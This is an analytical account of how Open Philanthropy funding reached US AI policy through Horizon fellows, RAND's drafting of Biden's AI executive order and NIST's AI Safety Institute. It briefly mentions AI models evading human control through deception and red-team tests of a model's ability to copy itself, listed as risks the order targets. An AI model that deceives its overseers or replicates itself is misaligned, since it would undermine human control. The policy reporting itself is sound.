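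Muehlhauser links Anthropic to the fellows more directly than the marriage or the old flat-share does. In a 2021 question-and-answer session, Open Philanthropy named him as the program officer for the fellowship, and by October 2023 he was on Anthropic's board. The fellowship put staff into Congress, so someone who had overseen it for its funder was now helping to govern a company with a large stake in what Congress did. There is no sign that he ever asked a fellow for anything. Open Philanthropy requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, close friends and financial ties at least once a year, and its lawyers decide which of these need action. These rules can keep someone out of a grant decision, but they do not cover a fellow's work in a Senate office.

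The critics expected the companies to gain mainly through licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

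Levine replied that rules aimed only at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, whose systems are less dangerous. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that limits on who may do "risky" work would favor today's leading companies. Both effects are plausible, because a rule that applies only above some level of capability costs the leaders money but also gives smaller rivals a reason to stay below that level. Which effect is larger depends on the cost of compliance and where Congress sets the threshold, and in October 2023 there was no statute from which to judge.

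### The critics

Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would focus on the wrong harms. Raji had attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives, and called the network's focus "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing. She wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has little patience for technology and may pass one law and then stop, so a law about hypothetical catastrophes could leave present harms unaddressed.

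Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight and David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected on ethics grounds. Stretton said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he called a conflict of interest. This was an overstatement, because a foundation paid the staffers and its link to the industry was through the people in the table. Skaggs, who was more careful, thought that routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask its source. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for congressional foreign policy staff through a separate foundation.

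Skaggs's complaint about disclosure is better supported than the idea of a secret operation. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, which carried the fellows' biographies, and Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of the first class, so a determined reader could have assembled most of the story. But a busy Senate aide who met a colleague from the "Horizon Institute" would not have known who funded it, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

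None of the four accused Open Philanthropy of helping the Democratic Party, and two of them had worked in Democratic politics or for a Democratic administration.

Politico returned to the subject at the end of the year in a long feature on effective altruists in Washington, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. The feature used stronger language and quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who used the phrase "epic infiltration". The politicians who objected most were Democrats. Senator Cory Booker said he was more concerned with the AI already sorting job applications. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina called extinction risks distractions from "the world of science fiction". Vice President Kamala Harris had criticized the focus on extinction risks less directly in a speech in Britain.

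Politico's coverage in late 2023 did not clearly link AI safety to either party. The movement's most combative defender in the feature was Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology group. He said that people who accused effective altruists of distracting Congress were "full of it" and were themselves part of a much better funded campaign for "woke" politics. His colleague Zach Graves, however, poked fun at the movement's philosophy. Senators Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, both said they were worried about catastrophe.

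The feature also contained a rare allegation that the money had changed someone's work. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on global catastrophic biological risks to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant in 2016 and that Open Philanthropy had not paid it to study existential risks. Nobody produced documents to support either account. Several other critics would speak only anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to the movement. Their fear of Open Philanthropy may have been mistaken, but it shows how much of the field depended on its grants.

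Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that experts disagreed about AI risk and that people had also derided the organization's pandemic work as speculative before COVID. He denied that focusing on catastrophe meant dismissing other research.

### Did Horizon screen for belief?

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Levine said that even before Horizon became independent, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". Enough of the early paperwork survives to check these statements.

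The claim about screening is the least supported by the evidence. Politico found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, so the document is ambiguous on its own. The public advertisements were more explicit. In 2021 Open Philanthropy listed three things it would largely look for besides seniority, and the first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" for the next class but still listed alignment with its priorities "in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" first. When asked how the programme differed from older technology fellowships, Open Philanthropy said it was "particularly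 excited" to support people who shared its focus on long-term implications.

The 2022 advertisement was for placements starting in 2023, so it covered the class working when Politico published its story. Zwetsloot's denial was only about the belief that AI will kill everyone, and a person can want to work on AI policy without holding that belief. But an applicant who thought the whole subject overblown would have seen those criteria as a reason not to apply. By October 2023 the wording about catastrophic risks no longer appeared on Horizon's website. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the current criteria, which include expertise in a technology but make no reference to the funder's priorities. Zwetsloot's reply therefore fits the fellowship's later criteria much better than those under which its first two classes applied.

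Levine's claim about separation is partly accurate. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the beginning, and nothing contradicts his account of the day-to-day work. But Open Philanthropy published the selection criteria, so it could influence who was chosen without taking part in interviews. Its page for the first class also shows that it planned to pay some fellows directly and that extending a fellowship required its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's.

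The documents support Zwetsloot's account of placement. Fellows drew up their own lists of possible host offices, the programme introduced them to those offices, and the offices decided whom to take. A fellow who found no host within the matching period had to leave the programme.

### What the fellows did

Politico wrote that Horizon fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. Its evidence was Open Philanthropy's general job description for a congressional fellow, which listed "drafting legislation" among the activities, and photographs of two fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices, inside the closed Insight Forum. This evidence shows that fellows had access, but it does not connect any of them to the text of a bill. The hosts gave differing accounts of the fellows' work.

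| Host in 2023 | Party | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | Democrat | The fellow always worked under senior aides |
| Blumenthal | Democrat | Would not say whether the fellow was working on AI licensing |
| Rounds | Republican | Did not reply |
| Young | Republican | The fellow worked on biosecurity, with limited involvement in AI policy |
| House Science Committee | Republican majority | The fellow worked on the committee's AI priorities, under its policy staff |
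| Senate Commerce Committee | Democratic majority | The fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired them |

Offices have good reason to play down a borrowed employee's role, so these statements are weak evidence that the fellows did little. They are somewhat better evidence that the fellows' work varied, which the Chronicle's interview also suggests. In it, Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who studied Russian biotechnology research and how to audit AI tools for equity, which is close to what Raji wanted. He also mentioned one who helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

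Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* provided better evidence of policy work. It drew on the profiles that Horizon publishes of its own fellows. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Many effective altruists and many national security conservatives favour controls on selling advanced chips to China, so it is difficult to say whose idea a given fellow was carrying out.

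The Examiner's main example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office and the office of Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote letters criticizing the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for top chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization", and a source close to Horizon said fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

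The Examiner also counted placements by party and found nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The count extends to late 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and excludes agencies and think tanks. But the six hosts in Politico's 2023 article were also evenly split, if each committee is counted under the party that controlled it. The Heritage Foundation, the leading conservative think tank, has also hosted Horizon fellows. These placements are hard to reconcile with a scheme to staff the Democratic Party, but they don't resolve the complaint from Skaggs and Stretton, which was about influence.

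### Fellows paid by technology companies

Zwetsloot and Levine both told Politico that other organisations also paid for technology fellows in Congress. Seven weeks after its first article, Politico published *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported on six new AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 percent of the money.

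The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that Congress would be writing AI rules before the next regular class of fellows arrived. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies concerned, and the fellows were in their offices by October. AAAS said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they went. Mundie did not consider industry money a drawback, because he thought good policy needs people who "actually are doing the stuff".

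Stretton compared this to banks paying for the staff of the Banking Committee. His phrase about the AI industry inserting staffers fits the AAAS fellows better than Horizon's. The commercial conflict was stronger at AAAS because OpenAI was directly helping to pay for people in the Senate, whereas the case against Horizon relied on a chain of investments, board seats and friendships linking fellows to the company. However, one donor's outlook was stronger at Horizon, because a single funder had created the programme and published what it wanted fellows to care about. At AAAS, five competing companies covered about a third of a six-person programme.

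Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 in what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds" to help start the new fellowship. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of Horizon's grantmaking, also lists $240,000 for TechCongress and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists. TechCongress and AAAS, which Levine and Zwetsloot had named as comparable programmes, have therefore both received Horizon money.

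TechCongress had the strictest policy on donors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had funded its launch, but by 2023 it had refused corporate money for two years and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was "a red flag". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which was looser about donors, had one fellow "presented by" Google and another "presented by" Facebook in the offices of two House Democrats. Graves said those arrangements were probably not illegal but were "almost certainly" unethical.

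Almost everyone Bordelon interviewed agreed that offices take such people because Congress is short of technical expertise. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions, and it has not funded a similar replacement. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but less than a third could. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, said "you get what you pay for" and pointed out that fellows who leave after a year or two take their knowledge with them.

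### The first conservative retellings

Bordelon's October article opened by describing the funder as an organisation "backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to leading artificial intelligence firms". The Daily Caller News Foundation, the news service of a conservative website, retold the story but opened by calling the funder a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization", and did not mention the AI companies until the second paragraph.

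The retelling covered the same fellows and offices and correctly labelled Rounds and Young as Republicans. Its new material was about the donors. It cited OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, for the fact that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, and the website InfluenceWatch for the claim that their foundations gave heavily to "left-wing causes". The first point is accurate and relevant to what kind of people the donors are, but neither is evidence of what a fellow did in Todd Young's office.

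The article also referred to Raji and Venkatasubramanian, critics whom Politico had named, only as "AI researchers" who thought the focus on extinction distracted from more urgent issues. Readers could not have known from it that these critics of a "left-wing" network wanted stricter rules on bias and privacy, a cause more common on the left.

*Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, published in the right-wing magazine The New American, used the same reporting differently. It quoted Raji but omitted bias, the first concern of hers that Politico listed. It concluded that Open Philanthropy was following the "authoritarian playbook" by cultivating fear to justify government control. Raji had objected that a licensing law would be the wrong regulation and would protect big companies, but the magazine presented her as opposing regulation in general. It also misreported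 Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, as $5.2 billion.

Outlets without a conservative readership framed the story differently. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, did not link the donors to a party. She discussed the fellows alongside the nearly $69 million that five big technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022, and presented Open Philanthropy as another example of Silicon Valley getting its way. All three retellings relied mostly on Politico for their account of the fellows, and both Lazzaro and The New American repeated Politico's doubtful claim about the law that lets nonprofits pay staff in Congress.

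In October 2023, the partisan version of the story added one adjective and a short paragraph about donations. This required no new facts about AI policy, so anyone who later wanted to attack AI safety as a Democratic cause could add the same details to almost any story about Open Philanthropy's grants. The donors' voting preferences and campaign donations were on the public record, while the party affiliations of the offices hosting the fellows took longer to explain.

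### Horizon in 2026

The Horizon Institute for Public Service kept growing despite the bad publicity. Its January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, reported that more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022 and that Horizon was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest class. By comparison, TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, all in Congress. Horizon said that a shortage of its own staff was the main obstacle to further growth. It has also started a part-time programme that gives people grants of up to $100,000 to move into AI policy.

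Pay has risen as well. In 2023, junior fellows earned $70,000 and most others $105,000. For 2027, the salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new class of senior fellows, who typically have 12 or more years of experience and may lead teams or advise senior officials. Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy or government. The programme's lasting effect is therefore probably in those later careers, when Horizon no longer pays the salary and no fellowship form would mention it.

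Horizon's funding is broader than in 2022 but still hard to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024.

| Grantmaker | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation | $11.8 million | 39 percent |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25 percent |
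| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21 percent |
| The other eight | about $4.3 million | 14 percent |

The second and third of these manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which individuals recommend gifts, so the filings list the manager rather than the donor. Nearly half of the money came through these two. Moskovitz and Tuna's share is at least 39 percent and could be much higher, so the question Zwetsloot left open in 2023 can't be answered from the filings. Horizon's other named supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon takes no corporate or government money.

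Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a donor who asked for a particular bill, but not one who expected, roughly as Open Philanthropy did in 2021, that more AI experts in government would mean more attention to AI risk.

The placements are now at least as Republican as Democratic. Binghamton University lists past hosts including the Commerce Department, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Hammond and Graves's Foundation for American Innovation. A July 2026 listing from the Horizon Institute for Public Service adds the White House and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. That month Horizon was also taking applications for an "AI Rapid Response Fellowship", meant to place experienced people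 in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

Horizon has also worked with the right on a small scale. In January it said it had recently launched the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior policymakers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* names the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, as a co-sponsor of the network. Hammond told Transformer that technical talent was scarce in general, "but especially on the right". Horizon has kept its older connections too, and in 2025 it was still advertising its fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum.

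Congress has done little to make such programmes unnecessary. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican, was recruiting what appeared to be the first such staffer.

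## December 2023 to spring 2024: RAND, Biden's executive order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seventeen days after Politico published its first article on the Horizon fellows. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the federal government, had helped draft the order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year. Critics of the fellowships had never been able to name a law or rule that the fellows had written, but in RAND's case they could point to a section of the order.

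### What the order asked of AI developers

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers much more than catastrophic risk. Its eight principles include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, so it addressed several of the harms that Deborah Raji had accused Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting. The argument about RAND mostly concerns section 4, on safety and security.

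The reporting rules in section 4 apply to "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third example owes most to AI safety research, whereas governments worried about weapons and hacking long before effective altruism existed.

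Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held a model's weights and how they protected those weights. Weights are the model's learned parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour.

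The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write the guidance for those tests. Until then, companies were to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and a model's ability to copy itself.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting rules were based on computing power. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

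None of these rules required a company to get permission to train or release a model, so this was not the licensing regime that Raji feared. Start-ups below the thresholds had nothing to report. Only the few companies with enormous training runs did, which weakens the theory that Open Philanthropy's allies wrote the rules to protect OpenAI and Anthropic. But Commerce could change the thresholds, and a later government could have used the reporting requirements as the basis for a licensing system.

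### RAND's part in the drafting

Most of what the public knows about RAND's role comes from a mid-December 2023 Politico report, which drew partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarized the report in a hostile but footnoted letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to his summary, senior information scientist Jeff Alstott and several colleagues at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4 of the executive order.

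Cruz also wrote that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had "openly admitted" days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. If Cruz meant Matheny's remarks in the recording, Matheny made them to RAND staff, and outsiders learned of them only when Politico did.

DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that spokesman Jeffrey Hiday described RAND's work on the order as ordinary think-tank business, doing research and sharing it with policymakers. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson said its contribution was initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI wrote that RAND had helped with "drafting the final documents", which goes further than either RAND's account or Cruz's summary of Politico's account.

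An AI researcher told Politico that RAND should have helped the administration carry out its own priorities instead of making initial recommendations. The researcher argued that by proposing key provisions, RAND had turned from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation". The conservative outlet Liberty Nation relayed the remark.

The disagreement is about who first had the idea of requiring reports. If White House officials had already decided to require them and asked RAND how to define the models, RAND was lending expertise. If RAND proposed the reports, it was making policy, though governments often take proposals from think tanks. This case was unusual because RAND had a large donor with strong views on the subject and the public didn't know RAND was drafting.

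Alstott made six policy recommendations in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and Cruz found all six in the order that Biden signed six weeks later. This is Cruz's best evidence of RAND's influence, though Alstott may have recommended things he already knew the White House was considering. His testimony made RAND's goals public, but RAND was hiding how closely it was working with the people who could order those policies.

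Officials also had their own reasons to worry. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that people in government were working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Beall had an interest in the subject because he by then ran a company that sold AI testing to the government, but the company took no philanthropic money.

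The concern about model weights was more contentious. RAND had published research on how to secure them, and one of its researchers, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat that AI might plausibly matter to national security within two years, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that his company guarded its weights for business reasons and that language models posed no existential threat. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs doubted that weights were what bad actors mainly needed. Both companies competed with Anthropic, which had made the security of its weights a priority.

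RAND's staff disagreed about effective altruism. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, called the debate between effective altruists and their opponents a distraction from AI policy. He denied that anyone could capture the institution, saying, "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda".

### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy made three gifts to RAND for emerging technology in 2023 and 2024, totaling $18.5 million. The purposes in the table come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) for the 2023 gifts, and from Open Philanthropy for the 2024 gift.

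| Date | Amount | Stated purposes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |

Separately, Open Philanthropy recommended $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had promoted Carrick Flynn's campaign, recommended that gift. Another $2.5 million for emerging technology followed in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

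Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend each gift. This gave it less control than a grant for a named project would have, but it already knew Matheny well, having provided almost all the funding for his previous think tank. It wrote that it was impressed by his past work.

The stated purposes of the funding don't mention an executive order. The April money was for producing information that policymakers needed, and some of it could have paid for the time of people who worked on the draft. Cruz later asked RAND which staff had advised on the order and which were paid by another organisation, so he evidently didn't know whether it had. The October gift came in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for much of the drafting.

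Luke Muehlhauser, who was on Anthropic's board in 2023, recommended all three gifts in the table. The order's rules gave Anthropic more work, and there is no evidence that he discussed the rules with RAND.

### Jason Matheny's positions

Matheny connects more of the organisations in this account than anyone else. He ran CSET, the Georgetown think tank, then held senior technology and national security posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, before going on to run RAND. Cruz's letter also lists him as a board member of the Horizon Institute in 2024.

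Matheny had left the White House sixteen months before Biden signed the order, but he had helped to staff it while he worked there. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that he brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, but taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, unlike that of the Horizon fellows.

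Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated their opinions.

Matheny's place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to defend. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in September 2023, names him among the first five trustees. The trust can choose a growing share of the company's directors, rising to a majority within four years. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company did not expect them to take part in everyday decisions. But for at least the last weeks before the order was signed, Matheny had a formal role in governing a company that section 4 was meant to cover,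 while RAND, which he led, was helping to write that section.

Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, the month of Politico's report. The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. That was a good reason, but it already applied in October. Cruz's letter, written nine months after Matheny stepped down, wrongly described him as a current trustee.

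### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, just before Politico's report on RAND appeared, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, with concerns about the new US AI Safety Institute. The administration had announced the institute on 1 November to carry out NIST's work under the executive order. It was to fund outside research as well as develop guidance.

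The signatories were three Republicans and three Democrats. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, a Republican from Oklahoma, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California. The other four led two subcommittees: Republicans Mike Collins of Georgia and Jay Obernolte of California, and Democrats Haley Stevens of Michigan and Foushee of North Carolina.

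Most of the letter's criticism was scientific. The members wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* quotes their complaint about organisations that made speculative claims about AI's benefits or risks without evidence, hid behind secrecy and produced results nobody could reproduce. They said some used tests without "construct validity", meaning the tests did not measure what they were supposed to.

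The members warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. They wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the same standards as other federally funded researchers, and they asked for a briefing.

They also had a more immediate grievance. Lucas's spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, told Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that NIST officials had privately informed committee staff on 2 November of plans to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then failed to mention the plans at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

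The letter did not name the two groups, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. According to Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a rough rewrite of Politico's story, RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented the report, and that the report had passed RAND's own review, including peer review. Both statements can be true, because a think tank can have experts review a report without submitting it to a journal.

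Politico reported the connection to effective altruism. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and an AI policy specialist at a major technology company, told it that RAND was one of the two intended recipients and that RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy worried committee members and staff. Vaughan would not confirm or deny that RAND was involved, and Lofgren's office declined to comment. Foushee's press release, which quotes the letter at length, and Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* mention neither RAND nor effective altruism. Someone who read only the Nextgov report would have thought the dispute was about grant procedure.

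Politico's sources may well have been right about what committee staff were thinking, since the RAND footnote was a pointed choice. But the six members signed a demand for open competition and better measurement, which would have applied equally to a laboratory with no connection to Dustin Moskovitz. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, welcomed the letter as a sign that Congress understood "how much measurement matters". She thought some of what passed for AI governance was ideology in scientific language.

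### What NIST did next

A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had decided nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of the November briefing, unless NIST had changed its plans in between. The spokesperson would not say whether officials had mentioned RAND to the committee. NIST later announced a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University for a research centre on measuring AI systems, but there is no sign that this money replaced either of the grants discussed in November.

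NIST had sought outside help partly because it was short of money. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to set up the institute, less than Open Philanthropy had given RAND the year before. For the 2025 budget, NIST asked for $50 million for AI, including $40.1 million for the institute. In written answers to the committee, NIST (2024) said it wanted to hire experts, test the most advanced models before release and write voluntary guidelines.

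At a hearing on NIST's priorities in May 2024, Lucas repeated the letter's warning that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", as OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas cautions against rushing AI research* (2024) reported. In his written questions afterwards, he asked why the institute needed $50 million and, rather inconsistently, why it had not published its vision document sooner. NIST replied that the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had started only in February and needed time to build a team. None of Lucas's seven questions mentioned RAND, outside grants for AI safety or effective altruism.

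### Paul Christiano's appointment

By the time of that hearing, the institute had already faced a more personal dispute about effective altruism. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that started a project to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Like Matheny, he was one of Anthropic's first five trustees.

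In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign because the institute was about to hire Paul Christiano. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source claimed that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. VentureBeat also reported a claim that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had chosen him herself.

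The evidence for a "revolt" was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not report that they worked at NIST. It did not say how many employees had threatened to leave, name any of them, or quote a letter or email. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied when it published the story. The story is believable, because some NIST scientists had good professional reasons to be uneasy, but the discontent could have involved a large part of the agency or only two or three people.

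Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert VentureBeat quoted by name, partly agreed with each side. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that the order required. Christiano was not a biologist or chemist, but he knew how to test AI models, and the order had asked NIST for guidance on testing them. Kaushik also wrote on social media that a quick hire was worth celebrating, given the order's deadlines.

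However, Kaushik understood the scientists' apprehension. He said NIST was used to carefully measuring things that exist, and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists. Kaushik's employer had itself received money from Horizon and an award from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, so hostility towards the movement's donors can't explain his sympathy for the staff.

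Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, responsible for designing and running tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes her describing the new leaders as "the best in their fields". Locascio, who headed the agency whose staff were supposedly in revolt, said she was "very pleased to welcome" them and that they would help establish the measurement science behind safe AI. Neither official mentioned the reported threats or effective altruism.

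The announcement listed Christiano's work at OpenAI and his nonprofits but omitted his role as a trustee at Anthropic, whose models the institute would want to test. He gave up that role the same month to take the job, which resolved the formal conflict. The omission was still a mistake, since Anthropic had published the trustees' names seven months earlier and any critic could find them.

Raimondo also appointed four people with different backgrounds, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who co-directed a centre on philanthropy, and a former government research manager trained in anthropology. The press paid more attention to Christiano. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him a "doomer", a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe, because he had once put the chance of AI ending in doom at 50 percent.

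### From a funding story to a Biden policy

In October 2023, Politico's reporting had connected Open Philanthropy's money to the offices of both Republicans and Democrats. After December, it also connected that money to an executive order signed by a Democratic president, through RAND, a think tank whose chief executive had worked in his White House. The connection gave Republicans a reason to take an interest in RAND's donors if they disliked the order, and to seek its repeal if they disliked the donors. Democrats such as Lofgren and Foushee had also objected, but to the AI Safety Institute's grants and methods, and they had no reason to campaign against their own president's order.

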